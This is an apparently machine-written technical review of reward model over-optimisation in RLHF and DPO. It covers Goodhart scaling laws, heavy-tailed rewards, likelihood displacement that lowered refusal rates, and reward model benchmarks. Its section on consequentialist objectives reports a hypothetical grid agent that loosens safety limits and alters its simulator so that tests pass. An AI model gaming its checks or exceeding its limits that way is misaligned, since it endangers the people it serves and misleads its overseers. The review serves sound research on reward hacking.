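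Other features of the set-up may make the results too optimistic. The gold model and the proxies all descend from GPT-3, so they may share blind spots that people don't have. The gold model's labels also always matched its scores, whereas human annotators' labels sometimes contradict theirs. The models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues caution that their formulas may not hold for policies that can.

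### How much improvement a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the greatest attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of log M and K limits the gain. Increasing the KL budget helps only if the data show which changes would improve the policy, and adding data helps only if the budget allows the policy to make those changes.

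The theory imagines a large pool of possible responses. Each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response in the pool suitable with probability p. The learner sees M comparisons between responses, then receives a prompt and chooses a suitable response. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards and earns the average. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy can beat this average by more than

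σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL limit, it uses a standard inequality that holds for every positive number t:

t × gain ≤ K + log(average of e^(t × (reward − mean)) under the reference policy)

With normal rewards, the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

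The proof of the data limit relies on counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The learner knows nothing about any other response, so choosing one gives only the average reward. On average, at most 2pM of the known responses suit the prompt, and even a learner that knew their exact rewards could do no better than choose the best one. The best of N normal draws is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. On some prompts the learner does better to settle for the average, and allowing for these replaces N with 1 + 2pM in the bound.

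For large M and K, a policy's gain can come within a factor of about √2 of this upper bound. Suppose the dataset compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which takes no more than M comparisons and ranks them completely. Given a prompt, the policy randomly draws about e^K of the suitable responses and returns the highest-ranked. This uses at most K nats.

Because of the logarithm, additional data soon helps little. The table shows the data limit when p = 1 and the KL budget is large enough not to matter.

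| Comparisons | Upper bound on the gain | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4.17σ | – |
| 30,000 | 4.69σ | 12% |
| 300,000 | 5.16σ | 10% |
| 3,000,000 | 5.59σ | 8% |

Going from 300,000 to 3 million pairs raises the bound by 8.3%, or by about 9% under the simpler formula √log M. The increase is larger when comparisons carry over less well between prompts, and is 17% at p = 0.001. The theory also suggests that the KL budget should grow with log(pM), so ten times more data justifies only about 2.3 extra nats.

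### How well the formula fits

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues updated the earlier experiment. Their gold model was a 70-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.3, and their proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, giving 300,000 pairs. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs, then optimised against each proxy using best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any n.

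For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, practically the same as log M, which explained 99.0%. The fit was worse for √M (80.3%) and M (57.1%). For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √log M predicted the peaks significantly better than all three alternatives.

The researchers then added noise by drawing labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of them. The fit fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log M fit slightly better than √log M for the smallest proxy. The experiments strongly support slow, logarithmic growth, but only part of the evidence supports the square root. The researchers selected from or reweighted pools of existing responses and never trained a policy.

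The theory accounts for the ceiling on true reward better than for the decline that follows. The ideal proxy in the proof scores each response by its expected true reward given the data. Raising this score also raises expected true reward, so harder optimisation eventually brings no further gain but never makes expected true reward fall. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured must come from reward models that are worse than this ideal.

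The proof also assumes that knowing one response's reward gives no information about another's. Real reward models do generalise, and in the test they had to, because every prompt was new. The probability p represents this generalisation, but nobody has measured it. The good fit is therefore better evidence for the growth rate than for the explanation for it.

The theory and the experiments also assume that the labels reflect the gold reward. Even the noisy labels favoured the response with the higher gold score on average. If annotators consistently reward sycophancy, the number of comparisons, M, limits how well a policy can satisfy the annotators, and the formula gives no guarantee about the intended objective.

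### Proxies that only work near the reference policy

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. According to *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), a proxy can meet this definition only if it is equivalent to the true reward up to scaling.

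Even a proxy reward that ranks every response correctly can rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 1. A policy that gives the best and worst answers equally often averages 1.5 on both. The first policy therefore has the higher proxy reward but the lower true reward.

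No learned reward model meets this standard, so failing to meet it is little help in predicting how a particular model will behave. In the example, a policy that fully maximised the proxy would always give the best answer. The result rules out a general guarantee, but optimisation won't necessarily move the policy in the harmful direction.

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a more realistic definition of reward hacking. They consider a proxy useful if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which in preference training is the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy lowers the true reward below the base policy's. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed correlated with short commutes under ordinary driving, but the correlation broke down when the researchers optimised for speed. They found the same pattern in pandemic control,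 blood glucose regulation and RLHF.

Proxy and true reward can be highly correlated under the reference policy even when optimising the proxy leads to very low true reward. Suppose half of the reference policy's responses are poor, with a proxy and true reward of 0, and 49.9% are good, with a reward of 1 on both. The remaining 0.1% are strange responses with a proxy reward of 3 and a true reward of −5. The correlation between the two rewards is 0.88. The table shows the policy that maximises the standard objective as the KL penalty coefficient shrinks.

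| KL coefficient | KL (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 5.6 | 2.71 | −4.13 |

Light optimisation helps because it mostly replaces poor responses with good ones. With a coefficient of 0.25, 85% of the responses are strange. An evaluation on a few hundred responses from the reference policy would probably have found none of them.

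Laidlaw and colleagues suggest replacing the KL penalty with one based on χ² divergence, which rises much faster than KL when a rare response becomes common. The χ² divergence is about 729 in the last row of the table, compared with 8 in the row above. They prove that a large enough χ² penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward, and that the penalty can be weaker when the learned and true rewards are more strongly correlated.

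Their penalty covers the situations an agent reaches as well as the actions it takes there. This matters for an agent that acts over many steps, but not for a chatbot whose whole response counts as one action. In their experiments, the method did better than the usual penalty, including in RLHF. But designers can't calculate the correlation without knowing the true reward, so in practice they still have to guess how strong the penalty should be.

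This account probably describes today's reward models best. Developers train and test them on responses from models close to the reference policy. If the reward models become less accurate further from that policy, we would expect the rise and fall in true performance that Gao and colleagues measured.

### When a KL penalty gives no protection

In the last example, a policy had to move several nats before the damage became severe. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a policy can reach an extremely high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence if the distribution of rewards is heavy-tailed. This means that the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x increases. Wealth and earthquake sizes are often thought to follow heavy-tailed distributions.

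A policy can exploit a heavy tail by behaving exactly like the reference policy most of the time and occasionally producing a response with an enormous score. If it does this with probability 1/t and the score exceeds t, the average score rises by about 1 or more. The table compares the KL divergence this requires for a heavy tail, where the chance of a score exceeding x is 1/x³, and for a light tail, where that chance is e^(−x).

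| Score t | Share of such responses | KL with the heavy tail | KL with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When the proxy reward has a heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to raise its average by a given amount shrinks towards zero as the scores become more extreme. A policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence from the reference policy. If the high scores come from errors, and true quality has a light tail, the true reward stays close to the reference policy's. The KL penalty is then almost the same as for a policy that hasn't changed.

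Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the KL penalty increases true quality without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also attribute the outcome to the tail of the error distribution. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

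Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used both models to score tens of thousands of random token sequences, and the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although the larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous.

They also searched for token sequences that the larger reward model scored highly. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's own texts, but the chatbot was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Making it 1% of the output would take 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

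These tests suggest that catastrophic Goodhart isn't the usual problem with language reward models, but they aren't conclusive, because they used two small models from several years ago and searched only a tiny part of the possible texts. Rewards based on money are a more likely source of heavy tails. A trading agent's profits can include rare, enormous gains, and capping its reward would teach it to ignore large losses as well.

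Gao and colleagues observed over-optimisation even though their models' errors were probably light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because the errors weren't independent of quality. For example, errors might average zero at every level of quality but be much larger for mediocre responses than for excellent ones. The highest scores would then go to mediocre responses with large positive errors. So light tails alone don't guarantee that a KL penalty will work.

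### From poor answers to catastrophe

None of these results shows how bad the outcome could be. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that perfectly optimises a fixed objective based only on outcomes. It mentions reward models trained on preferences as one way to obtain such an objective.

They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is a useless but harmless agent that knows nothing about its environment or what people want, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. The second is a highly capable agent that optimises an arbitrary objective and may destroy nearly everything people value in the process. An outcome is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of the two baselines.

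Under their assumptions, an objective that keeps a fully capable agent above the threshold must contain at least

(1/a) × D

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here a is the chance that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome, for the outcome where this chance is highest. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold and one with a probability close to the value of optimising an arbitrary objective. The factor 1/a appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, and so has to identify enough safe ones that the agent can reach at least one.

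For example, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits. A preference label carries at most one bit, so the 300,000 labels in the experiment by Aouad and colleagues would be far too few.

This number depends heavily on the assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues also analyse groups of outcomes that share the same value, and argue that the requirement usually remains enormous. But their argument assumes that a capable agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none of them. If some broad group of good outcomes is almost always within reach, 1/a is close to 1. A reward model built from a language model also already contains a great deal of information about what people value, so labels aren't its only source.

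The same paper shows that limited optimisation can help even when the objective contains very little information. Optimising a suitable proxy can improve on the agent's uninformed starting point if the designer keeps the agent close enough to that point and some of the best uninformed policies are better than others. This agrees with the early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves.

A chatbot that has moved a few nats from its reference policy is far from perfectly optimising outcomes in the world, so the result is more relevant to agents that control other systems for long periods. Marklund and colleagues imagine an agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. In their example, most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

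Designers can correct a fault once they notice it, but the theorem concerns faults they haven't thought of. It doesn't cover systems whose developers stop training early and deploy them with fixed parameters, since these systems don't explicitly optimise a reward while in use. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe.

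## What changes when the policy is trained directly on the pairs

DPO still learns a proxy objective, because it fits its implicit reward to the same labels as a separate reward model. But an error on an unfamiliar response affects the policy differently. In standard RLHF, training reinforces a bad response only if the policy generates it and the reward model overrates it. Developers can inspect those responses and retrain the reward model. In DPO, the policy and the reward are the same network, so a policy that overrates a response is already more likely to generate it. Standard DPO also generates no responses during training, so developers have none to inspect for the error.

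### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Gao and colleagues had measured over-optimisation only against separate reward models. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic study of it in DPO, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log-probability gap. They ran each method with seven values of β to vary the KL budget. In place of a gold reward, they used the models' win rates against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

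For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With loose KL budgets, most runs peaked after about 25% of the data and then got worse. The models hadn't yet seen any pair twice, so repetition can't explain the decline. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little decline when trained with IPO.

The formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), also fitted these win rates well. A quadratic in d, the shape of their best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well.

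Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs predicted the win rate. A length penalty didn't prevent over-optimisation. The main experiments used small models, one task and an LLM judge with its own biases, but Rafailov and colleagues saw similar trends with a Gemma model and with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

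### What the loss leaves open

The DPO loss depends only on how much log-probability the chosen response gains relative to the rejected one. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the dataset compares only two of them. The table shows two policies that training with β = 1 could produce, with natural log-probabilities in brackets.

| Policy | Chosen | Rejected | Unlabelled | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
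| Reference | 40% (−0.92) | 40% (−0.92) | 20% (−1.61) | 0.69 |
| First result | 73% (−0.32) | 7% (−2.62) | 20% (−1.61) | 0.10 |
| Second result | 10% (−2.30) | 1% (−4.61) | 89% (−0.12) | 0.10 |

In both results, the chosen response's log-probability ends up 2.30 above the rejected one's, so the loss is the same. But in the second, both labelled responses have become less likely, and the policy nearly always gives an answer that was not in any comparison. The policy's implicit reward for that answer is 2.88 higher than for the chosen one.

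A KL penalty calculated over all three responses would distinguish the two policies, because the first is 0.31 nats from the reference policy and the second is 1.15. DPO's loss uses only the probabilities of the two labelled responses, so it does not favour the first.

Rafailov and colleagues describe an even simpler case, in which A is chosen over B in one pair and B over A in another. The loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. This is true of a policy that splits its answers evenly between them, but also of one that almost always gives a third answer. They also trained a small network on a single preference in an artificial task, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. All three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

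Whether a fall in the chosen response's probability does harm depends on which responses become more likely instead. Developers often start with supervised training on the chosen responses, so almost any later change in the policy makes those exact texts less likely on average. In the summarisation experiments, win rates at first improved as these probabilities fell.

### How preferring "No" to "Never" can produce "Yes"

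Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the probability of the chosen responses. They used DPO to train models on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-word responses. When the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and "No" and "Never" became more likely.

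Training on one pair does not always make the chosen response more likely. It would if every response had its own independent score, but a language model calculates its scores from shared representations. The model represents the context as one list of numbers and each possible next word as another, then scores the word by how well the two lists match.

Suppose a single number represents how negative a word is, with "No" at 1, "Never" at 2 and "Yes" at −1. A word's score is this number multiplied by the context's negativity. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes the context less negative, because this lowers the score of "Never" faster than that of "No". If the context's negativity falls by 2, the score of "No" falls by 2, the score of "Never" falls by 4, and the score of "Yes" rises by 2. Initial probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5% for the three words become 24%, 0.4% and 76%.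 The model now prefers "No" to "Never" more strongly, as intended, but it usually says "Yes".

Real models use thousands of numbers and adjust the words' representations during training. Razin and colleagues show that the same mechanism operates in these models, and that displacement tends to be worse when the model represents the chosen and rejected responses similarly.

### When both responses are refusals

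The researchers then tried to train two chatbots to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each chatbot generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model ranked refusals above other answers. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a reward model determined which one was labelled as chosen.

Training made the models refuse less often, the opposite of its intended effect. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 74.4% to 33.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The rates on test prompts fell similarly. The labels weren't wrong, since no pair had a harmful answer chosen over a refusal. The loss had widened the gap in probability between similar refusals, and harmful answers became more likely.

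To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues developed the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

CHES = S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺

S⁺ is the sum of the model's internal representations at each position of the chosen response, S⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response, and the dot is the inner product. A higher score predicts more displacement. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs, and the groups with higher scores caused larger falls in the chosen responses' log-probability. Edit distance didn't predict the falls, so these results don't contradict Huang and Goyal's advice to select pairs with a small edit distance.

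Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more lowered refusal rates. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses also prevented the drop, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Using curated responses from a varied set of models prevented the drop too.

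Displacement is probably often harmless in general chat, where many answers are acceptable. But the refusal experiment also raises a concern about training on ties, because randomly labelling one of two similar responses as chosen led to similar drops in refusals.

### When every label looks certain

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identify another weakness in DPO's KL restraint. If a share p of the labels favours A over B, the policy that fits them exactly has

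odds of A to B = reference odds × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

If 80% of the labels favour A over B (p = 0.8) and β = 1, training multiplies the policy's odds of giving A rather than B by p/(1 − p) = 4. A larger β keeps the odds closer to their original value. But if every label favours A, p/(1 − p) is infinite, and the best-fitting policy never gives B, whatever the value of β.

Labels can look unanimous even when annotators disagree. If 80% of annotators prefer A, three labels will all favour A 51% of the time. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair looks certain on its own. But a language model generalises across pairs, so contradictory labels on similar responses can partly offset each other.

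In standard RLHF, regularising the reward model or stopping its training early keeps the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' rewards finite, so the KL penalty weight β still has an effect when the policy trains against that model. DPO has no separate reward model and so loses this protection, though developers can also stop DPO training early.

The alternative that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the average probability of winning a comparison instead of the log-odds. Under the log-odds, raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Under IPO, it is worth less than one percentage point. The loss for each pair is

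loss = [h − 1/(2β)]²

where h is the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses, minus the same gap under the reference policy. DPO always lowers its loss by widening the gap, but IPO has a target and pulls the policy back if it goes past. The table shows how often the ideal policy gives A when every label favours A and the reference policy gives A and B equally often.

| β | DPO | IPO |
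|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 51% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 99% |

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four actions, where it stayed near the reference policy when β was large. In the summarisation experiments, IPO usually reached a lower KL divergence than DPO or SLiC at the same β, which is some evidence that it also stays closer to the reference policy on language models.

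However, *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO restrains only the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, not either probability itself. Both responses can still become less likely, and Razin and colleagues found likelihood displacement with IPO too.

The fixed target can also leave a pair in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this happens when the reference policy favours the rejected response by more than the target gap. With β at 0.1, the target is 5 nats. If the reference policy favours the rejected response by 6 nats, a policy that fits the pair perfectly still favours that response by 1 nat, which is odds of about 2.7 to 1.

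### Comparisons with supervised training and KTO

Some methods don't use pairs. Supervised fine-tuning imitates good responses, while Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from individual responses marked as desirable or undesirable. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared both with DPO, using Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The training datasets contained deliberate shortcuts in either 10% or 90% of the examples. The table shows average accuracy with 10% and then 90%.

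| Task and shortcut | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, correct answers contain a particular word | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Maths, correct answers are all between 1 and 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Questions about a document, correct answers contain a date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Questions about a document, chosen answer is always "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |

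DPO and KTO did better than supervised training in maths but worse on most of the document tasks. Supervised training did worst when nearly all the data trained the model to reply "no answer", which is unsurprising because it works by imitation.

Shuieh and colleagues conclude that the best method depends on the task and the type of shortcut. But DPO's accuracy barely changed in most of these tests, so it may look robust because it changed the models very little. DPO made one pass over the data, while the supervised runs made three with a learning rate nearly seven times as high. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of the original models, which would help settle the question.

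### How the implicit reward generalises

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues reported early signs that DPO policies generalise about as well as policies trained with reinforcement learning, but called for more study. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) later compared the rewards rather than the policies. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, they found that DPO's implicit reward has limited ability to generalise when ranking responses.

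To find the cause, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same language models, with the same pairs and loss. The chosen responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed, in a few fixed wordings. Both types of model ranked pairs in the original wordings perfectly. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones got only about 2% right. Guessing would have got half right, so training had taught the implicit models to rank disagreement above agreement when the wording was new.

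An explicit reward model scores its internal representation of the whole response, which tends to be similar for two texts with the same meaning. An implicit reward is the sum of the changes in each token's log-probability. Making one phrase more likely can make a synonym less likely, because the probabilities of all the options at that point in the sentence must sum to one.

An implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, so having to learn both probably doesn't explain why it struggles. The evidence comes from a puzzle about finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit models identified valid routes with 99.3% accuracy on new networks, slightly better than the explicit models' 98.0%, but never produced a valid route themselves.

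The paraphrase test used only a handful of handwritten responses. More realistic tests used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. Explicit reward models were usually more accurate than implicit ones on new chat responses and on paraphrased or translated ones, though their accuracy also fell when the wording changed. Implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed from chat to maths or code. An explicit reward model is therefore the safer choice for new wordings, but not necessarily for new subjects.

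### When fresh samples help

Developers can run DPO in rounds, with the current policy generating new pairs for each round. This gives annotators a chance to correct a shift towards responses that the original data didn't cover. In the three-response example, the second policy gives the unlabelled answer 89% of the time. If each new pair were two independent responses from this policy, about one pair in five would compare that answer with one of the others, and the labels could push its probability back down. More training on the original dataset wouldn't add this comparison.

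Fresh samples help only if the two responses differ in a way that matters. The chatbots in the refusal experiment wrote their own training pairs, and training still made them less safe. Useful pairs can become rarer as a policy improves. If a model refuses each unsafe request 80% of the time, two independent responses include one refusal and one harmful answer 32% of the time. At a refusal rate of 95%, this falls to 9.5%, so developers need to generate more responses per prompt or add harmful answers from elsewhere. Harmful answers from a single outside model could introduce the same stylistic shortcut as a fixed pair of generators.

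The labels also have to come from a judge that can recognise the new mistakes. Some developers save money by using the policy's implicit reward to label the next round, but a policy that overrates a response will label it as chosen. Lin and colleagues recommend a separate explicit reward model instead. That brings back the component that DPO was designed to remove, and its errors can also carry over into the next round.

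## How reward models are tested and the gap reduced

Developers can test a separate reward model before they train a policy against it. The standard measure is accuracy on preference pairs kept out of the training data, meaning the share of pairs in which the model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Random guessing gets 50%.

### What held-out accuracy misses

The test pairs usually come from the same dataset as the training pairs, so they share its biases. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example in which the chosen response is longer in 80% of pairs, so a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. If a fifth of the labels are also random mistakes, a model that always recognises the better response scores 80% too, so test accuracy doesn't distinguish the two models.

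Benchmarks avoid part of this problem by collecting pairs separately and checking the labels. RewardBench, the first to be widely used, covers chat, safety and reasoning. But developers soon raised scores on it above 90%, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that raising the RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 brought no consistent improvement on newer benchmarks. Sixteen of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data.

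### Benchmark scores and trained policies

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unreleased questions from real users, so models are unlikely to have been trained on them. In most of the test, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three incorrect ones, so guessing gets 25%. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

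One part of the benchmark uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 3.0, "green" 1.2 and "brown" 1.0. Both correct answers score higher than "brown", but "red" is 1.8 above "green", while "green" is only 0.2 above "brown". A policy trained on these scores would learn to favour "red" over "green" much more strongly than "green" over "brown". The benchmark therefore also checks that the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

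Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict usefulness by having 113 reward models each select the best of 16 answers from a Tülu 3 model, on seven sets of tasks. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected.

Malik and colleagues found a much weaker link for reinforcement learning, which they tested with 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training, and DPO on the same preference data raised that to 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all roughly matched the DPO result. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had started from a different model than the policy or been trained on different prompts. The researchers therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead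 of using the model itself.

The difference may arise because best-of-n sampling is less demanding for a reward model than reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the reward model only has to compare a few ordinary answers from a fixed policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps moving towards answers that the reward model scores highly, so the answers being scored become less and less like those in a benchmark.

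### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still be a poor guide for training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, which measures how well the model separates the responses a policy actually writes:

variance = ½ × average of [r(y) − r(y′)]²

Here y and y′ are two independent responses from the policy to the same prompt. If their scores are nearly equal, the reward provides almost no signal for favouring one over the other. Razin and colleagues prove that, as the variance falls, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3).

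For example, suppose a policy writes three answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. Another scores them 0.98, 0.99 and 1, and gives low scores only to gibberish that the policy never writes. Both models are perfectly accurate, but the variance of the second model's scores is 2,500 times smaller, which makes the formula's lower limit on training time about 14 times longer.

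In the main experiment, a large reward model supplied the gold reward, and the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with several reward models. They first put all the models' scores on the same scale, so that no model had high variance just because its scores were larger.

| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
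| Trained on the policy's own responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on an equal mix | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold reward itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The gold reward with compressed scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes over the data, one learned reward model worked better than the gold reward itself. With longer training, this advantage disappeared, and true performance levelled off sooner and could fall.

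After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and a negative correlation with accuracy. The negative correlation depends partly on including the compressed model, and Razin and colleagues caution that it doesn't hold in general. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. In another experiment, a small public reward model had the highest variance for every policy tested, and training against it raised its score the most, but it was too inaccurate for the gold reward to rise as much.

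A reward model's usefulness therefore depends on the policy and the optimisation method. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice. For reinforcement learning, developers need to measure both the model's accuracy and the variance of its scores on responses from the policy they plan to train.

### Changing one feature at a time

Accuracy doesn't show why a reward model prefers a response. Bharadwaj and colleagues addressed this with their controlled pairs. RM-Bench, a public benchmark, similarly tests the effect of style by pairing a correct response with an incorrect one and varying how polished each looks. In the easy version the correct response looks more polished, in the normal version the styles match, and in the hard version the incorrect response looks more polished. The table shows accuracies that Liu, Zeng and colleagues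 report.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The first model did worse than guessing when style pointed the wrong way, although it scored 94.3% on the original RewardBench.

Developers can also plant a feature in the training data and see whether the reward model learns to reward it. Liu, Xiong and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of chosen responses. After training, they added it to a random share of a policy's answers and had the reward model pick the best of n answers, with n set to 8 or 64. If 5% of answers had the phrase, a reward model unaffected by it would pick answers containing it 5% of the time, while one that always preferred it would do so 34%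 of the time at n = 8 and 96% at n = 64. An ordinary reward model picked answers with the phrase more often than one trained with the data correction described below.

Models that pass one such test may fail another. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,203 matched pairs, each with a good response and one that exploits a known weakness of reward models. The pairs cover 13 patterns of exploitation, and the eight reward models tested failed severely on particular subcategories. These tests are less reliable when a rewrite accidentally changes the quality of an answer, and they cover only features that someone has thought to vary.

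### Repairing the preference data

If a reward model has learned the wrong rule from correct labels, developers can add pairs that contradict that rule. Moya and colleagues' tie training adds pairs of equally good answers. Liu, Xiong and colleagues reuse responses from other prompts, which requires no new labels.

Suppose a user asks how to poach an egg, and the dataset also contains answers about tax returns and bicycle repair. The method adds pairs in which either egg answer, including the originally rejected one, is preferred to the tax answer. It also adds neutral pairs, in which the tax and bicycle answers tie because neither answers the question. The tax answer may be longer or have more bold text, so a reward model can no longer predict the label from length or formatting alone.

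The method generates 14 extra examples for every original pair, most of them too easy to be useful. The researchers took a random half of these and kept only the ones where an ordinary reward model's prediction was off by at least 0.2. This expanded their 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million training examples.

| Measure | Ordinary reward model | With added pairs |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench average | 80.6% | 84.2% |
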